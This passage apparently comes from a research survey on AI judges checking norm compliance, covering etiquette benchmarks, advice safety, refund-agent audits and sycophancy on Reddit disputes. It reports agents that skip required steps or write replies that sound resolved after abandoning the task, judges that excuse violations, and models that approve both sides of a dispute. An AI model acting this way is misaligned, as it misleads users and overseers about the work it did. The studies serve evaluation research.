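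Models that saw the video had a similar problem. The researchers examined the reasoning behind 100 answers and attributed over 70% of errors to poor reasoning about norms and under 25% to misperceiving the scene. Models may also confuse what someone is doing with what the camera wearer should do. *EgoGapBench* (2026) describes a pilot study with 543 questions from the same test. When the researchers added an option describing an action visible in the video, models often chose it and their accuracy fell. Adding a random action had no such effect.

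Models can score much higher than this on other tests of norms. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 98.75% on written stories about five norms and 92.5% on pictures, though it did less well with norms about how to respond to violations. It scored 39.8% on the videos of Rezaei and colleagues, who deliberately chose cases where norms conflict. A checker may therefore do well when somebody plainly breaks a familiar rule, but badly when it has to decide which of two norms matters more.

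### Acting on a norm that nobody mentions

The camera wearer's question is partly about acting, but the model only has to recognize the best of five options. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each control a character in 550 simulated scenes. Each instruction gave an ordinary goal, such as going to a trash bin across the road, that the character could reach with or without breaking a norm. In the trash bin example, a crosswalk was visible, but the instruction didn't mention it.

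The models reached 67.4% of their goals but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. They violated the norm in about 70% of the trials in which they reached the goal. A checker who saw only that the character had arrived at the trash bin would miss all these violations.

The researchers then added different kinds of information for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Information added | Example | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
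|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| General norms | Five entries retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Kind of norm | "Please follow traffic rules" | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Scene description | A marked crossing is visible | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Specific rule | Use the crosswalk | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the scene to Gemini more than tripled its compliance, even though the scene was already visible in its input. Apparently Gemini had learned many of the norms but didn't recognize that what the scene showed was relevant to them. The description raised compliance almost to the level reached with the specific rule, but Gemini achieved fewer of its goals.

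The people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm applied and mentioned only the relevant facts, so they had already selected part of what the model needed to work out. Some descriptions also went beyond facts. The one for a task in a friend's house includes "You need to consider whether you should enter", which is practically an instruction to stay out of the bedroom. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to write a hint from the image and the goal, without being given the norm. With these hints, Gemini followed the norm 50.2% of the time, which is probably a better estimate of what a description can achieve when its writer doesn't know the answer.

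The entries from NormBank hardly helped. However, nobody checked whether the retrieved entries were relevant, and NormBank contains many doubtful labels, so this result doesn't show that general knowledge of norms is useless. Retrieval worked better for Rezaei and colleagues. GPT-4o's score on the video questions rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when it received five similar cases, but only to 41.3% with five random ones. A checker may likewise benefit more from a few similar cases than from a large collection of etiquette rules.

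Even with the specific rule, compliance across the three models rose to only 63.8%, and to 32% for waiting in line. Some failures are debatable. In one task, a hungry character wants to eat some bread, and the norm requires washing the plate afterwards. None of the models washed it when they had no added information or knew only the kind of norm. But the instruction mentioned only eating the bread, and many people would leave the plate until later.

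Newer models still have trouble with unstated norms. In *NormGym* (2026), Claude Opus 5 completed about 96% of its tasks, but did so while following the norms in only about 55% of trials. People did both in 88% of trials, and a language model given the norms in advance did both in about 90%.

Neither experiment had models judge the same actions, so neither shows directly that checking is easier than acting. Zhao and colleagues found checking easy for their scoring program, which had the rule and a complete record of the character's actions. In the crosswalk task, the program only had to test whether the character stepped onto the road outside the crossing. Some tasks also required judging what the character said, and for those a model judge's verdicts matched a person's on 238 of 240 samples. But the researchers had already decided which norm applied and what counted as breaking it.

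### The same dinner in different countries

Anyone who knows the local conventions can see what is wrong with jumping a queue, but a visitor from another country may see everything that happens and still not know the rule. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The rules behind the stories come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on interviews with people from each community.

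In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The story doesn't mention a country. According to the Cultural Atlas, an Egyptian host would prefer him to leave a little food, as a sign of abundance. A model has to classify his behavior as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral, meaning that it neither follows nor breaks the rule.

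The researchers gave models one of three kinds of context: the country alone, the country with an abstract value, or the explicit rule. The table compares the three most accurate models with people.

| Checker | Country | Country and value | Explicit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 59% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 62% | 88% |
| People | Not tested | 92% | 96% |

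The value helped much less than the rule. People in different countries can share a value and express it in opposite ways. In Michael's case, the value is respect and appreciation for the host's effort. He was trying to show that by emptying his plate, so a checker who doesn't know the Egyptian convention would probably approve.

People did well when given the country and the value because they already knew the conventions. They were graduate students from India, China and South Korea who judged stories set in their own countries, with only 12 stories per country. An Indian student would presumably do worse on stories about Egyptian dinners. The result shows that the country is enough context for a checker who knows its customs, but it doesn't show that people are better than models at judging foreign customs.

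The accuracy figures may understate how well the models did when they were given only the country. In a story set in Mexico, Alex offers some lunch to a friend who arrives unexpectedly. The correct answer is "neutral" because the hidden rule is about complimenting the food. A model given only the country is marked wrong if it calls the offer acceptable, though few people would object to it.

Recall avoids this problem because it counts only the stories that break a rule. The five best models averaged 43% recall when given the country, 51% when given the country and value, and 85% when given the rule. So they missed more than half of the violations when they had only the country and had to supply the convention themselves.

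When the rule had nothing to do with the story, the models recognized this only 42% of the time, compared with 98% for people. In the remaining cases, they called the behavior acceptable or unacceptable anyway. A checker with a long code of conduct could make the same mistake by applying a rule to a case it doesn't cover.

A country's name also only roughly identifies which customs apply, because customs differ between regions, social classes and families. The Cultural Atlas mostly describes the dominant culture. If a Korean family hosts a dinner in Cairo, labeling the setting "Egypt" may mislead the checker. Even when given the country's name, models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic ones. GPT-4 also wrote the stories, which may have made them easier for it.

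The models in this study are old, but newer ones still struggle with images. *NormViz* (2026) tested whether models can judge the behavior in an image by the norms of a named country. When the researchers scored the images in groups, the best models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored only about 20% to 25%. The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to recognizing culturally specific things in the images. A checker that knows a country's customs will still apply the wrong norm if it mistakes a funeral for a party.

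### Whether judges use what they are given

The results with explicit rules suggest a simple remedy, which is to tell the judge the local convention. This works only if the judge follows the convention even when it would otherwise have decided differently. In *SAFETY IS CONTEXTUAL, LLM-JUDGES ARE NOT*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model judges on a related problem. The judges decided whether requests that people might send to an AI system were safe under a written policy.

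The researchers first explained unfamiliar terms to the judges. They used 194 English requests containing slang or references to events after July 2024, when the training data of many of the judges ended. The explanations raised the judges' F1 scores by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. The effect ranged from a gain of 0.09 for one model to a slight loss for another. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining local terms did not consistently raise scores, perhaps because most of the judges already knew the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm on either set.

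Alloula and colleagues then changed the policy and measured how often the judges' verdicts flipped. One new policy classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another was stricter than the original and classified even neutral questions about sensitive topics as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, a judge that followed the new policies would have changed over 15% of its verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average, so they made at most a third of the necessary changes.

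The researchers also removed the original policy, and the judges' accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its earlier level. The judges had apparently been applying standards they learned in training, which happened to resemble the policy. A test with only the original policy would have made them look good at reading policies. For the same reason, a judge of manners could score well on American etiquette without using the rules in its instructions.

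Two further experiments suggest that the judges understood the new definitions. In the first, a policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, and most judges classified every request about sports correctly. Some judges, including models from the Claude family, misclassified 15% to 45% of the requests that were really dangerous but didn't involve a ball. In the second, the researchers kept the changed policies but asked the judges to sort requests into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". The flip rate more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the policies required. The judges seem to have fallen back on their own standards when the label was "unsafe".

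These results may apply only partly to manners. Developers train models extensively to recognize dangerous requests, but probably train them much less on questions such as whether to leave an empty plate. Models with weaker defaults should follow a stated rule more easily. The etiquette stories support this, since stating the rule doubled the models' recall. However, Rao and colleagues used real conventions, many of which may already have been plausible to the models. They didn't test the same story under two opposite rules, whereas Alloula and colleagues did test opposite policies.

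Judges are more likely to ignore a convention about manners when it also involves safety. For example, a judge may flag crude jokes about sex or drinking among friends even after reading that everyone in the group welcomes them. Giving models definitions of reclaimed slurs has had mixed results, which is consistent with this.

A judge that accepts any description of the local convention is easy to fool, because the description may come from the person whose conduct is under review. A judge should follow a changed rule when the change comes from someone entitled to make it, such as the group's moderator, and give less weight to a claim from the person accused of breaking the rule. Alloula and colleagues didn't test whether judges can make this distinction.

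Anyone who plans to use a model judge for etiquette can run a similar test by presenting Michael's empty plate once with the Egyptian rule and once with a rule that guests should finish their food. If the verdict stays the same, the convention isn't affecting it, and a longer description may not help. The test should also include a rule about something else, such as gifts, because a judge that applies every rule it receives may mark Michael's behavior as wrong under a rule unrelated to dinner.

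## AI advice and customer service graded from the request and the reply

Reviewers of advice and customer service often see only the customer's request and the reply. That may not be enough to tell whether the adviser or agent followed the norms of their role, because even a sensible reply to a reasonable request can break them. Advisers have to suit their advice to the client, so a reviewer needs to know something about the client. Service agents have to follow a procedure, so a reviewer needs to know which steps they took.

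### The same advice for different clients

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a verdict on advice depends on who receives it in *Safe for Whom?*. They drew on Reddit posts to assemble 48 questions about health and money, such as whether to pay off debt or invest. The questions contained no personal details. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

People with professional experience in healthcare or finance then invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability and filled in 14 facts about each, including income, debts, health and family. The most vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as poverty, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model scored the safety of the replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and again for particular clients.

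| Advice | Adviser | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

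Without a client profile, the judge rated the replies at about 5, which the scale defines as safe. For highly vulnerable clients, the same replies scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For clients with low vulnerability, the scores given without a profile were slightly too harsh, although the difference for Gemini's health advice could be due to chance. Scores given without a profile therefore seem to fit a client who is fairly secure but not especially so.

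One of the invented clients is a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia. She asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommends that she eat a bit less, weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist every two weeks. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse for her. The judge gave the reply a score of 5 without her profile and no more than 3 with it.

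Another example is less convincing. A delivery driver with two children, no savings and $3,500 in credit card debt asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The reply suggests putting the money in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues object that he would lose money because his card charges far more interest than the account pays. If the rates are 20% and 4%, he would lose about $47 a month. But the reply also tells him to pay off expensive debt. The more serious problem is that it puts this step after building an emergency fund, which could use up the whole inheritance.

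Some of the difference in scores may come from the judge's instructions. When the judge had a profile, it could add a point for a client with strong resources and subtract one for a client with several constraints. This rule could explain about half of the 1.8 to 2.2 point drop for highly vulnerable clients, and all of the increase for clients with low vulnerability, which was less than a point. No human experts checked the judge's scores, and Kempermann and colleagues trust the direction of the differences more than their size.

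### Whether the adviser should have asked

The judge was told in its instructions that the AI adviser didn't know the client's background. The scores therefore measure how risky the advice was given the true facts, not whether the adviser behaved properly given what it knew. But not knowing doesn't always excuse an adviser, because asking is part of the job. A financial adviser who recommends an investment without asking about debts has done something wrong even if the client turns out to have none.

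Even if a checker knows nothing else about the client, it can see whether the adviser asked for more information. The reply to the delivery driver gives him a complete plan and only then, at the end, invites him to share the amount and his debts. The weight-loss reply tells people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, also at the end. A checker that reads closely could object to this order, but it couldn't tell how much the order might harm a particular client.

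Clients may also volunteer the relevant facts. In another experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. With five facts, the average gap between the blind and informed scores for highly vulnerable clients shrank from about two points to 0.7–0.9 in finance and 1.3–1.4 in health. The facts could help the adviser give better advice, and the blind judge could also read them in the question. But the clients' full profiles still made a difference to the scores.

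The researchers chose the facts using two rankings. Professionals ranked facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and ordinary users of language models ranked the same facts by how likely they would be to mention each one. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts per health topic and 3.75 per finance topic. This suggests that clients know roughly what an adviser needs, although they may not actually write what they say they would.

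On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among the ten professionals who ranked the facts for each topic was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for drinking and other risky habits. A form listing what an adviser must ask about debt should therefore be fairly easy to write, but someone writing a similar form about drinking would first have to settle which facts matter.

### Real conversations and remembered facts

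Invented clients may have more dramatic problems than real ones. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, avoided this by collecting the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with their consent. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 concerned health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the replies on the scale Kempermann and colleagues used, and each conversation received the score of its worst reply. In each country, between 21% and 26% of the health conversations scored 3 or below, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted as high-risk.

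They then built a profile of each user from the user's messages in earlier conversations. A smaller model extracted lasting facts relevant to health, such as a chronic illness, a habit or a family conflict. The judge scored the replies again with this profile. Only 5,657 conversations, from 427 people, came after the user had revealed something useful, so the comparison covers about a third of the health conversations.

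| Country | Conversations | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile | Low-risk conversations that became high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% | 26.0% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 26.1% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% | 26.3% |

Giving the judge the user's profile raised the share of conversations rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile became high-risk. Only 5.6% to 9.9% of the high-risk conversations became low-risk, typically because the profile showed that the danger didn't apply to that user. If the verdicts with the profile are correct, the judge without it identified about 59% of the high-risk conversations across the four countries.

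In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy weightlifting to a user who wanted to tone their muscles. The blind judge gave the advice a 6, citing a minor risk of injury from poor form. When the judge had the user's profile, which mentioned past surgery on the small intestine, the score fell to 1 because heavy lifting could cause a hernia or internal tearing. In another case, ChatGPT encouraged a user to grow closer to a relative. The score for that advice fell from 7 to 1 when the judge knew that the relative had abused the user in childhood.

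Advice about fitness and lifestyle changed most. Depending on the country, 28% to 38% of these conversations were high-risk without profiles and 55% to 68% were with them. Advice about symptoms and existing conditions changed less. People who ask about an illness usually have to mention it, whereas someone who wants an exercise plan may not think to mention an old operation. A checker that asks for more context only when a conversation sounds medical would miss many of the cases where context matters most.

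### How far to trust the profiles

Like Kempermann and colleagues, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella let the judge adjust the overall score by a point according to the user's vulnerability. They argue that this rule didn't cause the drop, because three other ratings that the rule didn't apply to also got worse when the judge saw the user's profile. The rating for likelihood of harm rose by 0.55 to 0.73 points and the one for severity by 0.32 to 0.39, while the rating for adequacy of warnings fell by 0.39 to 0.49. The larger change in likelihood makes sense, because a judge can tell from the advice how bad a hernia would be but has to know about the surgery to see that one is likely.

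This answers the objection about the one-point rule well, but the instructions differed in another way. Before rating anything, the judge with the profile had to consider whether the user's age, habits, family, money and other circumstances created additional risks or barriers. The instructions were less direct about considering what might protect the user. A judge who has to look for risks in so many areas may find some that don't matter. Giving the judge a different user's profile would show how much of the drop comes from searching for risks.

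A profile is also a summary, so it can omit or misstate facts about the user. The model that wrote the profiles had to keep lasting traits and leave out single events, though a single event can matter greatly to someone asking about medicine. The judge's instructions included a warning that the extracted phrases could be repetitive, contradictory or inaccurate. Users mention only some of their problems to ChatGPT, so a profile that lists no illness doesn't show that the user is healthy.

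The profile may even describe the wrong person. Depending on the country, only 46% to 64% of the health conversations were clearly about the user's own health. The rest were about a dependent or someone else, or didn't make clear whose health it was. If a woman with an ulcer asks what her son should eat, her ulcer is irrelevant. The judge could often tell from the conversation whom the advice was for, but its instructions were to decide whether the advice was safe for the user.

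It is also unclear how much ChatGPT could have known. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe the profile as what the model could plausibly have known, because it contained only facts from earlier conversations. But the conversations go back to December 2022, when ChatGPT couldn't carry information from one conversation to the next. An adviser who has forgotten a client's surgery may still have given dangerous advice, but a reviewer would criticize the adviser for not asking rather than for ignoring known facts.

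The evidence that the judge was right is limited. One author read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without a profile and found a specific fault in every one. That supports those ratings, but it doesn't test the verdicts that changed when the judge saw the profile. In the hospital study described earlier, the model judge rated about twice as many decisions as potentially unsafe as the clinical raters did. If Gemini is similarly strict, the true share of dangerous advice would be lower than in the table.

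Giving a checker this much information also raises a privacy problem, because people who tell ChatGPT about an illness may not expect a separate program to compile a medical profile of them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles could stay on the user's device, expire after a time or remain under the user's control.

### A refund that skipped a step

In customer service, the missing facts are about what the agent did rather than about the customer. Mohammadi tested model judges on a simulated support desk that handles refunds. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and check whether the customer is eligible. It then refunds exactly the authorized amount, or hands the case over if no refund is due, and replies to the customer.

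A script produced 100 correct runs, and Mohammadi created 300 faulty ones, each by changing one step of a correct run, so the right verdict on all 400 was known in advance. The simulated payment system, like many real ones, issues a refund whether or not anyone has checked eligibility. An agent can therefore skip the check, refund the correct amount and send the customer the same reply a careful agent would have sent.

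Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. The judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5, was given only the request and the reply, yet it flagged 34% to 76% of these faults. It flagged these cases because of the replies themselves, and it flagged replies just as often when the agent had done everything right.

Mohammadi's name for the correction described earlier is paired discrimination:

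Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [J(fᵢ) − J(cᵢ)]

Here fᵢ is a faulty run, cᵢ is the matching correct run, n is the number of pairs, and J is 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it doesn't. One kind of fault consists of looking up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The judge flagged 17 of the 50 runs with this fault, a recall of 34%. It also flagged all 17 of the matching correct runs, so

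Δ = 17/50 − 17/50 = 0

A judge that flagged every faulty run and no correct one would score 1.

Subtracting the judge's overall false alarm rate is simpler than comparing each run with its own correct version, but it can be misleading because the false alarms were unevenly distributed. The judge flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs, including 13 of the 17 full refunds but none of the 50 cases in which the agent correctly refused a refund because the item was non-refundable, the time limit had passed or the order belonged to someone else. A refund without an eligibility check can occur only where the agent issues a refund, which is where the judge's false alarm rate was highest. The judge's recall for that fault was 74%. Subtracting 33% leaves 41 points of apparent skill, whereas comparing each run with its own correct version leaves none.

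The table also shows the results when the same model received every step and instructions to check each one against the procedure. The Δ values cover the 251 faulty runs whose correct versions were among the 100.

| Fault | Reply changes? | Recall, request and reply | Δ, request and reply | Recall, every step | Δ, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
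| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

When the judge could see the steps, it caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. Recall alone can mislead, as the last row shows. The judge distinguished runs with invented promises from correct runs about equally well in both conditions, although its recall was much higher when it saw only the request and the reply.

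In an extreme example, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was given every step and caught 99% of the faults, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs. Recall can change even when the judge is given no new information. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the faults that left the reply unchanged fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

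A company that relied on the reply-only judge would also waste a lot of time on false alarms. If 5% of cases contained a fault, only about one in 11 flagged cases would actually contain one.

### What the judge sees and what it has to do

The successful judge had both more information and different instructions. To separate their effects, Mohammadi also showed the judge every step but asked it to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to. On faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was 0.69 with this instruction and 1.00 when the judge had to check each step. Telling the judge to check each step without showing it the steps didn't help.

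Even when asked only about the reply, the judge flagged all 100 refunds that were for the wrong amount or issued without an eligibility check. It flagged 32 of the 50 searches for an invented product's policy, but only six of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy. The judge seems to have detected the serious breaches without being instructed to follow the procedure step by step, and that instruction made it detect the minor ones too. AI assistants that handled private information likewise did better when instructed to consider the relevant norm.

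A compliance checker also needs to see the request, because the request determines what the agent may do. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) found that judges caught almost no violations when they couldn't see what the user had asked for.

The invented promises show that a judge can fail to use evidence it has been given. Mohammadi added one of four false sentences to otherwise correct replies. One was a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found each one correct and approved the run with 92% confidence. It caught all eight replies that promised a voucher, but only one of the 42 with the other three sentences. Taking a majority vote of three attempts didn't help, because the judge mostly made the same mistake each time.

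The perfect score on hidden faults also depends on how Mohammadi created them. Each faulty run contained a single error in a short, fixed procedure. In the runs with a wrong refund, the reply still stated the authorized amount, while a real agent would probably report what it had paid. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 handle 60 cases itself, and all 20 of its replies about refunds stated the amount it had refunded. A reviewer who knew the correct amount could have spotted an error from such a reply.

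A program that checked those 60 cases against a set of rules found faults in 13, all of which Qwen2.5 had abandoned too early. When Qwen2.5 judged the cases with every step in view, it flagged only six of the 13. It missed seven in which it had looked up the order and then written something that sounded like a resolution. When it saw only the request and the reply, it flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 cases that the program had passed. The numbers are small, and the program couldn't detect every kind of fault. But the model missed more than half of its own known mistakes when it had the full record, which doesn't support the idea that checking is easier than doing.

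### A full transcript that wasn't enough

Longer and more varied work is harder to check. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 300 tasks, many of which involved simulated services such as email, calendars and customer support. In 86 of the tasks, rules forbade certain actions until a stated condition was met. For example, an agent could not close a support ticket before solving the customer's problem. In another task, the agent receives an email request to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. The agent breaks a rule if it writes to any of them without first asking which one is meant.

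A program detected violations by comparing these rules with the agent's recorded actions. The researchers then gave a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the full transcript, including every action, and the program's code, which stated the rules exactly. The judge still missed 12 of the 27 violations the program had found in the work of five agents.

Missing evidence doesn't explain these errors. When Ye and colleagues added the logs kept by the simulated services, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms in 50 clean cases. Two human reviewers, who didn't know which system had flagged what, confirmed all 12 from the evidence. The result was similar in a larger comparison of 14 agents, where the judge missed 37 of 96 violations.

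Ye and colleagues conclude that the judge couldn't reliably apply a rule to a long record and sometimes made excuses for the agent. The judges that ignored changes to safety policies had also been given the relevant rule. Gemini 3 Flash is a fairly cheap model, so a stronger judge might do better. The instructions may also matter, since Mohammadi's judge had one short procedure to follow and had to comment on each step.

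The comparison included only the 27 violations that the program had found, so it can't show any that the program missed, and it doesn't show that programs are better judges in general. Ye and colleagues use programs to check conditions that they can state exactly and model judges to assess matters such as the quality of a reply.

Even a rule that seems exact may need interpretation. Mohammadi added a rule requiring the agent to take every step in the prescribed sequence. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order twice instead of reading the policy, with no false alarms on the scripted runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 cases that Qwen2.5 had handled without breaking the original rules. In 17 of these, the agent had handed the case over without checking eligibility, which the procedure required. In others, it had only handed over the same case more than once, and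 someone still has to decide whether such a harmless repetition counts as a violation.

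## Disputes told by one side

People who ask others to settle a quarrel usually write the summary themselves. They decide which facts to include and how to describe them, and they care about the verdict. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", one party describes a conflict and strangers judge whether that party was in the wrong, usually without hearing from the other side.

### The forum and its verdicts

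Commenters use standard labels, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) explain in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. YTA means that the narrator is at fault, NTA that the other party is, ESH that everyone is, and NAH that nobody is. A commenter who can't tell writes INFO, for "more information needed". *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) merges the first four labels into two, counting ESH as a verdict against the narrator and NAH as one in the narrator's favor. Users vote comments up or down, and researchers often treat the label in the top comment as the crowd's verdict.

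*Scruples* (2020) used the forum's posts to build a dataset for language models. The dataset contains 32,766 stories, posted between November 2018 and April 2019, and 626,714 judgments. It records the share of commenters who gave each label, as an estimate of how likely a member of the community is to hold that opinion.

Stories have 19 judgments on average, but the median is only eight, which is too few to settle a close case. If 60% of the community would blame a narrator, eight randomly chosen members would produce a majority against the narrator 59% of the time, a tie 23% of the time, and a majority for the narrator 17% of the time.

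Even a top comment with many votes may not represent what most people think. For *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people to judge posts whose narrators the top comment had condemned. The participants agreed with the top comment only 62% of the time. As with online comments, people may disagree because they read the story differently or because they hold different norms. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) therefore compares models with the whole spread of human verdicts instead of the majority verdict.

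### Approving both sides

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models side with the narrator when the crowd doesn't. Eight models judged 4,000 posts, half of which the crowd had decided against the narrator. On average, the models cleared the narrator in 42% of those cases, ranging from 18% to 65%. In one post, the narrator had found no trash bins in a park and left bags of trash hanging on a branch. GPT-4o praised the narrator's intention to clean up. The human commenter pointed out that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their trash home.

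A model could reach such verdicts because it agrees with whoever is asking, or because it is more lenient than Reddit. To separate these explanations, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, used 1,591 posts in which the crowd had cleared the narrator and the other person seemed clearly in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's viewpoint. Eleven models then judged both versions separately, answering only YTA or NTA. A model that answered NTA for both versions had approved both parties to the same dispute.

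The models did this in 48% of pairs on average. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 65% for DeepSeek-V3.

ELEPHANT also measures whether replies validate the user's feelings, soften criticism or accept the user's framing. These measures partly reflect tact. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments to engage more with the narrator's perspective. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on sycophancy. Approval of both sides is a better measure for a compliance checker because it depends only on the verdicts.

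Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test with newer models on 1,000 of the pairs. They submitted each pair through both the programming interface (API) that researchers normally use and the chat interface that the public uses.

| Model | Approved both sides, API | Approved both sides, chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
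| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The stories were identical in both columns, so missing facts and loaded wording can't explain the differences. Klem and Peters suggest that the models are warmer in chat products because companies add instructions there, but their study couldn't test this. For three of the four models, testing only through the API would have substantially underestimated how often the chat product approves both sides. The fourth, DeepSeek, approved both sides less often in the chat product than through the API.

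### What approval of both sides can mean

In the original post of one example from Klem and Peters, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get mad at their mother for going to a sports bar without making dinner first. In the flipped version, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers" without making dinner for her child and a cousin.

These two questions differ in three ways. The facts differ, because the mother mentions coworkers but not the bar. The wording is more favorable to her, because "much-needed" presents the evening as something she deserved. The user is also different, so a model that tends to agree with its user would now favor the mother.

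The two questions also concern different actions. A teenager can have good reason to be annoyed about an evening out even if the outing was reasonable, so approving both isn't necessarily inconsistent. A Reddit commenter could have answered NAH ("no assholes here"), but the models had only two labels.

In another dispute, a parent asks whether it was wrong to tell a daughter, "You know nothing, you are young and stupid". GPT-4o found neither of them at fault, while Gemini found the parent at fault. The parent's own account includes the insult, so GPT-4o's verdict can't be explained by the parent hiding it. That makes this pair of verdicts stronger evidence against a model than the previous pair.

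Cheng and colleagues argue that people would support only one side of each conflict, whatever their norms. But the Reddit crowd read only the original posts. Some people might also clear both narrators if they read each story separately. Without data on how often they would, it is unclear how much of the 48% is a fault in the models.

The instructions for rewriting the stories may also have inflated the rate of double approval. GPT-4o was supposed to change the narrator's question to "Is this person the asshole for doing this to me?" An NTA answer to that question would clear the original narrator again, which is consistent with the first verdict. The published examples ask about the new narrator's conduct instead, so GPT-4o evidently didn't always follow the instruction literally. The problem would affect only the posts where it did.

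### Facts that the narrator leaves out

In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project from early 2026, Wang found that 52% of the flipped stories had lost important details in the rewriting. When Wang kept only the faithful ones, the measured rate of double approval fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. The lost details may not account for the whole drop, because the faithful stories may also differ in other ways, such as describing simpler conflicts.

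ELEPHANT can't show what happens when a narrator deliberately hides something. GPT-4o wrote the flipped story from the original post alone, so it could lose or invent facts but couldn't restore any that the first narrator had left out. A real mother, for example, might have said that she left money for pizza. To measure the effect of such omissions, researchers would need accounts written by both parties, or the full facts of a dispute so that they could remove the most damaging one.

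The closest evidence comes from facts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva added to posts. Some counted against the narrator, such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way," and others against the other party, such as a statement that they had "done this kind of thing before". Both kinds shifted blame toward the person they counted against. A narrator who mentions only the other party's history can therefore influence the verdict without saying anything false.

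### Loaded wording

The same study also tested self-serving wording that added no facts. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged posts from early 2025. Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

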